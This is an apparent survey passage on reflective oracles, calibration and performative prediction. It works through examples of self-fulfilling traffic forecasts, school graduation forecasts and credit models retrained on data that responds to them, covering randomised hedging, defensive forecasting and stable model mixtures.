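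Such a rule can only choose among oracles that are already consistent. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium for agents that always choose the best reply, and no choice of oracle can improve on it.

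### Aiming for better outcomes than Nash

Agents can reach better outcomes if they use the oracle for something other than finding best replies. Suppose a program queries the oracle for its own probability of cooperating and the other player's, each to within a tiny error. If some small change in both probabilities would benefit both players, the program shifts its own probability slightly in that direction. Otherwise, it cooperates with the probability that the oracle returned for it.

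A report is wrong if the program would respond by changing the odds by more than the error, so the only consistent reports are those that leave no room for mutual improvement, up to small errors. If the players cooperate with probabilities c and d, they earn 1 − c + 2d and 1 − d + 2c. Increasing c and d together can benefit both players unless c or d is already 1. When two copies of the program play each other, at least one therefore almost always cooperates, and mutual defection is no longer consistent.

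This program does very badly against an opponent that always defects. Both players would still gain if both cooperated with higher probability, so the program keeps raising its own probability until it almost always cooperates and earns almost nothing. A designer can prevent this by making the program defect whenever its expected payoff is clearly below 1, the payoff a player can guarantee by defecting. The designer could set a higher minimum, but if two programs each require 2.2, both end up defecting, because their payoffs never add up to more than 4.

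The stag hunt is also a problem for this approach. When both hunters pursue hares, no small joint change helps either of them, so the program can remain there. Another version could keep raising its probability of pursuing the stag up to 3/4, where a partner has reason to join in. But if the partner always pursues hares, this version earns only 0.75 on average instead of 3. Even when the program works, many outcomes can't be improved for both players at once, and which of these occurs still depends on the oracle.

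### Approximating the oracle

No program can replace a reflective oracle. If one could, the liar machine could use it to calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question about the machine, instead of asking the oracle. The machine would return 0 if that probability were above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be certain, so the oracle would always have to give the correct answer, but the machine's output would make that answer wrong.

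The original existence proof gave no way to construct a reflective oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at the odds of each answer that converges to the right odds. Their program does this by searching through partial oracles.

1. List all possible questions in a fixed order.
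2. At stage k, write down odds for the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run each program in those questions for k steps, using the odds written down so far. If a program has already shown a probability that contradicts the table, reject the table.
4. Extend an acceptable table to one more question and a finer grid. If no extension is acceptable, go back and try a different table.

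Each stage has only finitely many tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path never ends. The search therefore revises each part of the table only finitely many times before it settles on a path that converges to a reflective oracle. But nobody can tell in general when the last revision has happened, so a user who stops the search has no guarantee of how accurate the current answer is.

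The result also implies that no single method can use reflective oracles to decide whether arbitrary programs halt, even though the oracles give information about what programs will return. Leike and colleagues explain that the random answers remove enough information to prevent this.

### Learning to predict equals

The agents so far have had access to one another's code. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who instead have to learn their opponents' strategies from experience. These players start with a probability for each strategy an opponent might be using, update them by Bayes' rule, and always play a best reply to their current beliefs. If their initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies their opponents actually use, play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth.

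This condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then always defect. A best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a strategy they haven't considered. Adding that strategy changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best replies again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

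Leike and colleagues solved it with the class of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. The class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. A program with the oracle can also form beliefs about the entire class and use the one-question method to choose a best reply to those beliefs, so the best reply is in the class too.

A grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee that players reach an equilibrium when they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of repeated Matching Pennies who are each convinced that any departure from their routine would probably bring them zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both think it too dangerous to try, so they never reach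 an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player draws one possible environment at random, with odds given by their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The random draws make the player explore. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this in a game a program can simulate, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1.

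In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game. They argue that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution for that case, and they give one that needs no deliberate exploration. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up playing close to half heads and half tails.

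John Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorems had seemed to rule this out. They assume that for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose moves the randomised strategy always plays with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class breaks this assumption. They list all programs and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th program's move and plays the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic program on the list in at least one round.

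Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a more worrying objection in 2001. If a small random amount is added to every payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. In Matching Pennies, they would either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they had learned. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can restore exact ties, because it decides how to treat programs that never halt, and these programs affect the players' beliefs. This answers the objection for players with an ideal oracle, but players who have only an approximation, and whose payoffs shift slightly from day to day, have no such way to stay exactly indifferent.

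The players also need to share one oracle. Suppose one stag hunter's oracle has both hunters pursuing the stag, while the other's has both pursuing hares. Each oracle is self-consistent, but the first hunter goes after the stag alone and gets nothing. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a common oracle in the real world, although they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

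Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma above thinks there is a probability m that its opponent will make the same choice as it does. It expects 2m if it cooperates and 3 − 2m if it defects, so it cooperates when m is above 3/4, and two identical copies would therefore cooperate.

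This goes beyond Nash equilibrium by changing what counts as a rational choice. Fallenstein and colleagues' agent compares actions only by what they cause, and by that standard defecting still gains 1 whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for agents that reason from evidence, and prove that their agents converge to a version based on the agents' own beliefs, provided they have a grain of truth. They show that reflective oracles can supply this grain of truth. They also construct an alternative to these oracles, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent forecasts about programs that use it.

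### The bridge with an ideal forecaster

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the oracle to forecasting a sequence of events. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that combines the forecasts of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Ordinarily, the programs cannot compute the combined forecast, and an adversary who can see it may exploit this limitation. For example, if every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before, an adversary who uses the forecasts to choose the other digits can prevent the ordinary method from learning this rule. With a reflective oracle, the programs can use the combined forecast, and the method always learns the rule.

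Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds for every possible sequence. The proof considers a program that adjusts the mixture's forecasts, for example by lowering all those in a certain range. This program is part of the mixture, so its total advantage over the mixture can never exceed a fixed limit. If forecasts in that range stayed too high on average, the program's advantage would grow without limit. The average error must therefore shrink to zero in any range that the forecaster keeps using, as long as the range has gradual edges, so that forecasts near its boundary count for less.

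This result implies that such a forecaster's announcements on the bridge would converge to 1/2, and that the bridge would jam on half the mornings in the long run. If the forecaster announced more than 0.51 on infinitely many mornings, the bridge would be clear on all of them and those forecasts would always be too high. Likewise, infinitely many forecasts below 0.49 would all be followed by jams and so be too low. The forecaster can therefore make either kind of forecast only finitely often, and the same is true for any narrower band around 1/2. Yet every forecast of 1/2 or less is followed by a jam and every higher one by a clear bridge, so anyone who sorts the record at exactly 1/2 will find that the outcomes were perfectly predictable.

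## Randomising forecasts over many rounds: calibration

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but a short program can still forecast traffic on the bridge well on average over many mornings. It needs no information about how commuters respond to the forecasts. It records its past errors and chooses each new forecast so that the errors tend to cancel.

### What calibration measures

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, called forecasters well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give a probability of 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time in the long run. To measure how far a forecaster falls short, sort the days by forecast. If the forecaster announced c on n(c) of the first T days, and the event happened on a fraction ā(c) of those days, the calibration score is

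K = Σ (n(c)/T) × |ā(c) − c|,

with one term for each forecast used. Suppose it rained on 24 of the 60 days with a forecast of 0.3, and on 30 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.8. The errors are 0.1 and 0.05, so K = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Sorting the rounds by forecast is essential, as the forecaster who announces the previous day's outcome illustrates. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that this forecaster's average forecast matches the average outcome to within 1/T, whatever the outcomes are. But on the bridge, a jam follows every forecast of 0 and a clear morning follows every forecast of 1, so K is 1, the worst possible score.

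Calibration lets people use a forecast as a probability without knowing how the forecaster arrived at it. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes an online retailer whose old forecasting model was poorly calibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate, well-calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the staff adjusted.

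A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. If it rains every other day, someone who always announces 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who announces 100 per cent on rainy days and 0 per cent on dry days. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to show that calibration is a weak test. The average squared loss is 1/4 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

### The argument of Oakes and Dawid

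Dawid proved that coherent Bayesian forecasters, who update one consistent set of beliefs, are certain that they will be well calibrated. He doubted that any could be calibrated for every possible sequence of events. Oakes proved that none can be in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985).

Suppose the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, so the past record fixes the next forecast. Oakes makes the chance of rain depend on that forecast. If the forecast x is 1/2 or less, the chance is x + 1/2. If the forecast is higher, the chance is 1/2 or less. The chance never equals the forecast, so if the forecaster keeps using a given forecast, the share of those days on which it rains won't match it.

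In Dawid's version, also from 1985, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. This is the threshold example with the opposite outcome when the forecast is 1/2. Every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2, so K never falls below 1/2.

The opponent in this argument doesn't need to see the forecasts, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate each one from the past and could even write down the whole troublesome sequence before the first day.

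### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Randomising prevents the opponent from calculating the next forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can match forecasts to observed frequencies as closely as desired, whatever sequence of events occurs.

One proof uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player has a good enough reply to every mixed strategy of the opponent, the theorem guarantees a single mixed strategy that is good enough against all of them. A forecaster who knew the opponent's odds of rain for tomorrow could announce those odds, rounded to a nearby value on a grid. The theorem therefore implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the odds can do as well by picking a value from the grid at random, with suitable probabilities.

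### Hedging between neighbouring forecasts

For yes-or-no events, Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives an explicit lottery, which needs only simple arithmetic.

1. Choose a grid of forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and try each once. For each value c, keep a running error e(c), the share of days on which the event followed that forecast, minus c.
2. If some value has an error of zero, announce it.
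3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values, c₁ and c₂ = c₁ + 1/N, where e(c₁) is positive and e(c₂) is negative. Such a pair must exist, because the error at 0 cannot be negative and the error at 1 cannot be positive.
4. Announce c₁ with probability |e(c₂)|/(|e(c₁)| + |e(c₂)|), and otherwise announce c₂.

These odds make the expected value of e(c) zero. If a is the outcome, 1 or 0, the new error at the chosen forecast is a − c, which offsets the old error when the two have opposite signs. If w is the probability of announcing c₁, the average product of the old and new errors is

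E[e(c)(a − c)] = a × E[e(c)] − E[c × e(c)] = w × e(c₁)/N.

The outcome a no longer appears in this quantity, so the opponent can't affect it, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration score is at most 1/(2N) in the long run. No method using this grid can guarantee a lower score, because if the event happens each day with probability 1/(2N), the nearest forecasts, 0 and 1/N, are both wrong by 1/(2N).

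The forecaster has to use finer and finer grids to remove the remaining error. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that a version of Oakes's counterexample returns if the precision of the forecasts stays fixed. On a given grid, the error beyond the permitted margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that this is the best possible rate in general.

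Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because the forecaster corrects the past record without predicting anything. They suggest that this makes it less surprising that election forecasters and prediction markets are well calibrated, though they don't claim that these forecasters deliberately hedge. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibrated forecasts have vanishing calibration errors under all bounded proper scoring rules at once, not just squared loss.

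### What the opponent may see

The opponent may know the algorithm, every past forecast and outcome, and the probabilities used to draw today's forecast. But they must choose today's outcome before learning which forecast was drawn. The guarantee therefore applies only if the forecaster keeps each forecast secret until people have acted, which rules out publishing it beforehand.

This condition matters in the bridge example. Suppose the forecasts are multiples of 0.1. During the 11 trial mornings, the bridge jams after each forecast from 0 to 0.5 and is clear after each higher one. The error is then +0.5 at 0.5 and −0.6 at 0.6, so the algorithm issues 0.5 with probability 6/11 and 0.6 with probability 5/11.

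Suppose first that commuters know only the odds, and drive if the average announcement is at most 1/2. The average is 6/11, so they stay at home. If the lottery picks 0.5, one of the two mornings with that forecast has had a jam, so the error at 0.5 falls to zero. The next day the forecaster announces 0.5 with certainty, everyone drives and the error at 0.5 becomes positive again. If the lottery picks 0.6, the odds stay the same the next morning. As the record grows, the error at 0.5 shrinks and the lottery almost never picks 0.6.

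If commuters hear the number drawn, as in the original example, a jam follows every forecast of 0.5 and a clear morning follows every forecast of 0.6. The errors never change, and the forecaster keeps drawing forecasts with the same probabilities.

| | Commuters know only the odds | Commuters hear the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run forecasts | 0.5 on nearly all mornings | 0.5 on 6/11 of mornings, 0.6 on 5/11 |
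| Jams after a forecast of 0.5 | Half the time | Always |
| Long-run calibration score | 0 | 6/11, or about 0.55 |

The score in the last column is far above the guaranteed limit of 0.05. Yet the average announcement is 6/11, and the bridge jams on 6/11 of mornings. The forecasts fail only because the test treats 0.5 and 0.6 as unrelated.

### Smooth calibration

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, argue that the usual calibration test is too sensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. Judged separately, both forecasts look badly wrong, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, which is exactly 30 per cent.

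Smooth calibration compares averages over nearby forecasts, with weights that fall gradually with the distance between forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee any desired level of smooth calibration, even if the opponent sees each forecast before acting. For the bridge, the forecaster can alternate between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent. The bridge then jams every other day, and every forecast is close to 50 per cent.

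Foster and Hart's 2021 paper argues that the weaker test does decision makers little harm, because someone whose choice depends on a tiny change in the forecast should be almost indifferent between the options. The bridge example shows that this needs qualifying. Suppose a commuter gains 1 from driving on a clear morning, loses 1 in a jam and gets 0 at home. If they drive when the forecast chance of a jam is 49.99 per cent and stay at home when it is 50.01, they hit every jam and miss every clear road, and average −1/2. Someone who ignored the forecasts and always drove would average 0. Foster and Hart suggest responding gradually, for instance by tossing a coin when the forecast is close to 1/2, which also gives an average of 0. But if every commuter did that, the response function would be continuous and a correct single forecast would already exist.

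If the response is continuous, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must make forecasts close to a fixed point in most rounds, since otherwise the outcomes would keep differing from the forecasts. The same reasoning applies to games. When all players see the same deterministic, smoothly calibrated forecast of everyone's play and make nearly best replies that vary continuously with it, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. If each player instead relies on a separate randomised forecast, only the long-run frequencies of play approach an equilibrium, and it is a weaker kind in which the players' choices may be correlated.

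With many interdependent forecasts, a method that guarantees smooth calibration must in general be able to solve fixed-point problems that researchers believe cannot be solved quickly. The hidden lottery only requires solving a linear programme, a standard and much easier problem, although a fine grid covering a hundred roads would still have an enormous number of points.

### Defensive forecasting

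Another deterministic method is based on betting against the forecaster. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, imagine a gambler called Skeptic, who tries to get rich by exploiting errors in the forecasts. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every p the forecaster might choose. If the forecaster announces p and the outcome is y, Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). A positive stake is a bet that the forecast is too low, and a negative stake is a bet that it is too high.

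If S is continuous, the forecaster can always stop Skeptic from gaining:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p, so that nothing is at stake.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1, so that y − p cannot be positive.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0, so that y − p cannot be negative.

Since S is continuous, it can't change sign without passing through zero, so these cases cover every possibility. The forecaster doesn't need to predict y, and it makes no difference if an opponent sees p before choosing y.

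A useful forecaster needs a Skeptic who bets on miscalibration. In the K29 algorithm, the stake at a forecast p is a weighted sum of past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on errors made at forecasts near p. For example, if outcomes have exceeded the forecasts around 0.3, the stake there is positive, and the forecaster looks for another point where the stake is zero. A computer can find one by repeatedly halving the interval.

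Perdomo and Recht explain why this keeps errors small with the simplest case, in which all past errors count equally and add up to S. After the next outcome, the square of the total error is

(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The forecaster makes the middle term zero or negative, and the last term is at most 1. The square is therefore at most T after T rounds, so the average error is at most 1/√T. The same calculation, with the weights included, applies to the errors near each forecast.

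In the bridge example, these forecasts converge to 1/2, as they would with a reflective oracle, and anyone who splits the record at exactly 1/2 can again predict the outcomes. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who measures forecasts with limited precision can detect this pattern, but they accept that a forecaster seems to need randomisation to pass a test with such a sharp cutoff.

The deterministic and randomised methods are closely related. Suppose a defensive forecaster privately arrives at 0.52 and announces 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. As the private forecast rises, the probability of announcing 0.6 rises gradually, so the average result of a test changes continuously, even if the test treats 0.5 and 0.6 as unrelated. Perdomo and Recht use this kind of random rounding to turn smoothly calibrated forecasts into calibrated ones. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous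 and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves more generally that smoothing a discontinuous test in this way turns the deterministic method for continuous tests into a randomised method. This only works if the opponent chooses the outcome before the announced forecast is drawn.

### Perdomo's answer to the question of 1954

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the 1954 theorem's assumption that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, and shows how to find suitable forecasts from data.

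Suppose a school forecasts each student's chance of graduating. A student's features x, such as past grades, come from a fixed distribution that the forecasts do not affect. The school announces a forecast p, which it may draw at random, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, including with sudden jumps. The school doesn't know how y depends on x and p, and sees only the outcomes. This setting excludes students who change their features to get a better forecast, and students whose prospects depend on their classmates' forecasts.

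Perdomo judges the forecasts by a collection of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass to within ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which Perdomo treats as the 1954 requirement. If c is 1 for students with low grades and 0 for everyone else, the test compares the two averages within that group. Choices of c that also depend on p test for calibration within groups, called multicalibration.

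The forecaster can pass such tests as follows.

1. Choose a deterministic algorithm, such as K29, that keeps errors on the tests small even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
2. Run it on n students in turn. For each student, the algorithm fixes a rule that turns features into a forecast. The school announces the forecast, observes the outcome and updates the record.
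3. Save all n rules. For each new student, pick one of them at random with equal odds and announce its forecast.

A student responds to the announced number, however the school arrived at it. The lottery's average error on new students is therefore the average of the saved rules' errors, which the record from step 2 estimates. Let |C| be the number of tests, and B(n) the largest total error that the algorithm allows on any test over n rounds. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

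B(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

For K29, B(n) is at most √(n|C|). With ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 0.12 after 10,000 students and 0.012 after a million. The error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary learning, where forecasts don't affect outcomes, and the computing time is similar. But the procedure updates after each outcome, so it works better for traffic, which the forecaster can observe the same day, than for graduation, which takes years.

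Each saved rule is deterministic, and only the choice among them is random. In the bridge example, K29 produces a history of forecasts near 1/2, some followed by jams and others by clear mornings. Drawing at random from this history recreates the lottery at the jump, which no single rule could replace.

The K29 guarantee requires the tests to be continuous in p but not the response, so Perdomo moves the 1954 continuity assumption from the audience to the tests. In the bridge example, a test that sharply separates forecasts of at most 1/2 from those above it would still fail. The restriction to continuous tests matters little if nobody cares about small differences between forecasts. But if a school gives help below an exact cutoff, the forecasts on either side can still misstate what will happen to the student.

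Passing the right tests also makes the lottery performatively stable. For any rival rule h,

(h − y)² − (p − y)² = (h − p)² − 2(h − p)(y − p).

If the forecasts pass the tests h(x) − 1/2 and p − 1/2 to within ε, the last term averages at most 4ε in size. The first term on the right is never negative, so the rival's average squared loss on the data the lottery produces can be at most 4ε lower than that of the forecasts. Earlier methods for finding stable models generally required the data to change gradually with the forecast.

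### Accurate forecasts that are undesirable

Stable forecasts are not necessarily good. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 after a forecast p of 1/2 or less, and p − 0.01 after a higher one, so any single forecast is off by 0.01. If the forecaster instead chooses with equal probability between 1/2 and a number just above it, the average forecast equals the event's frequency. These forecasts also pass every continuous test as closely as desired, provided the two numbers are close enough together.

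The outcome is then almost a coin toss, and the squared loss is about 1/4, nearly the worst any forecast can produce here. Announcing 0 would make the event happen 1 per cent of the time, and announcing 1 would make it happen 99 per cent of the time, so either would have a loss of only 0.01. The lottery's announcements are hardly closer to the resulting probabilities, since each also misses by about 0.01. On the original bridge the lottery does not increase the loss in this way, because no single forecast there has a loss below 1/4.

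Perdomo concludes that good forecasts should steer events as well as match them. But a low squared loss is a poor guide to which outcome is better. Suppose the event is graduation, and almost everyone fails after a forecast of 0 while almost everyone graduates after a forecast of 1. Both forecasts then have the same loss. Perdomo notes that the forecaster can choose a loss that rewards the desired outcome, but someone then has to decide which outcome to reward.

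Calibration doesn't settle that choice either. In the earlier bandwagon example, the pollster could forecast 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and any of them would come true if published. If the pollster ran the hedging algorithm on vote shares, all three forecasts would have an error of zero after the trial round, and step 2 allows the pollster to announce any of them. The candidate would get 20 per cent of the vote if the programmer had told the computer to pick the lowest, and 80 per cent if the programmer had told it to pick the highest.

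## Randomising over models: performatively stable mixtures

Perdomo's procedure for schools assumes that forecasts can affect whether students graduate, but not the records the forecasts are based on. Records often change too. When a bank scores loan applicants, some close accounts or pay off cards to look like safer borrowers, so the choice of model affects who seems creditworthy as well as who repays. If the bank retrains on the new data, applicants adjust again. Choosing a model at random, with suitable probabilities, can remove the bank's reason to keep retraining, and the proof of this assumes nothing about how applicants respond.

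### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, a list of numbers such as the weights that a credit score gives to income and to open accounts. A distribution map D maps each θ to the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants change the features they can control to lower their predicted risk, and they change a feature more if the model gives it more weight.

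Their convergence theorem relies on three quantities.

- The sensitivity s limits how strongly the data respond. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they produce differ by at most s. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
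- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary.

If the deployed model moves by a distance of 1, the data move by at most s, which changes the slope of the loss by at most sβ. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most ρ = sβ/γ. If two banks start with different models and each retrains once, the distance between their models is multiplied by at most ρ. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining therefore converges to a unique stable model. Halving the distance to it takes at most one round if ρ is 0.5, but can take 69 rounds if ρ is 0.99. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that this rate cannot be improved without further assumptions.

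The theorem also fails if the loss has no curvature. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the data point y = sθ with s > 0, and the loss is θy. The only stable model is 0. If the bank starts anywhere else, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is, because the best reply to a positive y is −1 and the best reply to a negative y is 1.

Retraining on older data as well as the latest can help the forecasts converge. In a related setting with a different measure of sensitivity, Khorsandi and colleagues show that averaging the last two datasets gives convergence when their counterpart of ρ is as high as 1.15, while ordinary retraining can fail above 1. Averaging the whole history can help more. When commuters' thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, copying the latest outcome drove the forecasts away from the correct value of 0.5. Announcing the average of all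 past outcomes instead produces forecasts of 0.51, 0.475, 0.519, 0.497 and 0.4996, which then settle at 0.5.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

A stable model always exists if the data respond continuously to the model, the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameters lie in a bounded, closed and convex region. This result by Perdomo and colleagues extends the 1954 fixed-point argument to predictive models. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1.

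PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a short program describes a very large network of one-way links. Each point has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated points. If we know where a path starts, we know that it ends somewhere, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut to its end. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and researchers widely believe that no fast method exists for it.

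Anagnostides and colleagues show that the search for a stable model can contain any other search for a fixed point. Take a continuous rule T that sends each point of a region to a point in the same region. Suppose that deploying a model x produces the data point

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

and that the loss is the squared distance between the model and the data. The best fit is then g(x), so x is stable exactly when T(x) = x. If λ is small, g(x) stays close to x and ρ is barely above 1. However, x − g(x) is only λ times x − T(x), so a small λ makes a poor fixed point of T look almost stable. The problem is therefore hard near ρ = 1 only if the forecaster wants a very precise answer. With squared loss and a response that follows a straight-line formula, the problem is hard for an error tolerance of 0.0001 even if ρ is at most 1.007.

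They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If the forecaster can learn about the response only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining would return, the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst-case results, and the responses that make the problem hard may be rare in practice. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable models are hard to find when applicants adjust their features as the usual theory assumes, and suspect that this case is easier. A bank could force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that makes its loss more curved. But the penalty changes which models count as stable, and a heavy penalty can eliminate the useful models.

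### What a stable mixture requires

As in the first section, let L(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying φ. Suppose a school district draws its model θ from a lottery. Farina and Perdomo call the lottery an ε-stable mixture if, for every single model θ′,

E[L(θ, θ)] ≤ E[L(θ′, θ)] + ε,

where both averages are over the model drawn. The left side is the lottery's own loss, and the right side is the loss θ′ would have had on the same data, plus ε. The smallest ε that works is the lottery's stability gap, which measures how much the district could seem to gain by replacing the lottery with one model.

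In the original threshold example, where the bridge jams if the forecast is at most 1/2, the gap depends heavily on which forecasts are in the lottery.

| Forecasts | Mornings with a jam | Average squared loss | Loss of the best single forecast on the same outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | All | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, equal odds | Half | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 or 0.52, equal odds | Half | 0.2602 | 0.25 | 0.0102 |

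The lottery between 0 and 1 is worse than no lottery. The lottery between 0.50 and 0.52 is nearly stable, and it gets closer to stable as the higher number moves toward 0.50.

The gap never reaches zero, however. The best single forecast has a loss of 1/4 if the bridge jams half the time, and a lower loss at any other frequency of jams. The lottery's loss is at least 1/4, and equals 1/4 only if it always announces 1/2, in which case the bridge always jams and the gap is 0.25. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a similar example in which every lottery has a positive gap. In general, a forecaster can therefore aim for a gap as small as they like, but not for exact stability.

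### From low regret to stability

An online learner deploys a model, observes the resulting data, adjusts the model and repeats. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When the loss is convex, standard algorithms achieve this even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model.

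Applicants who react to a bank's model are an opponent of this kind, even if they mean no harm. The learner therefore doesn't need to hide anything, unlike the hedging forecaster in the previous section, who must keep each forecast secret until people have acted.

Farina and Perdomo turn low regret into stability as follows.

1. In each round t, the learner deploys a model θₜ and observes a data point zₜ from the distribution D(θₜ). The algorithm then picks the next model.
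2. After T rounds, the learner forms a lottery that gives each of the T models a probability of 1/T.
3. Take any rival model θ*. Let eₜ be the loss of θₜ on zₜ minus the loss of θ* on zₜ. By the definition of regret, the sum of all the eₜ is at most the regret.
4. If someone draws θₜ from the lottery and deploys it again, its expected disadvantage against the rival is L(θₜ, θₜ) − L(θ*, θₜ). The lottery's expected disadvantage is the average of these T numbers.
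5. The past determines θₜ before zₜ arrives. So whatever happened earlier, the expected value of eₜ is exactly L(θₜ, θₜ) − L(θ*, θₜ). The differences between observed and expected values therefore cancel on average. (Mathematicians call such a series of differences a martingale difference sequence.)
6. The lottery's expected disadvantage against any rival is therefore at most the regret divided by T.

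No step uses any property of D, so the data can jump when the model changes slightly, and the features can change along with the outcomes. The result in step 6 is an average over all possible runs of T rounds. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo add a sampling-error term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

The known regret limits for each algorithm then give the rates. Online gradient descent moves the parameters a small step downhill after each data point. Let G be the steepest possible slope of the loss, and B the greatest distance between two models. For a convex loss, the gap is at most

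3GB/(2√T),

and for a loss with strong convexity γ, it is at most

G²(1 + log T)/(2γT).

The second limit also applies to follow-the-leader, which retrains on all the data so far. Squared loss and log loss, two of the most common losses in machine learning, usually aren't strongly convex when a model has several features, but another standard algorithm shrinks the gap almost as fast for them. Perdomo's 2025 result had already given stable lotteries without assuming continuity, but only for squared loss, yes-or-no outcomes and features that do not change.

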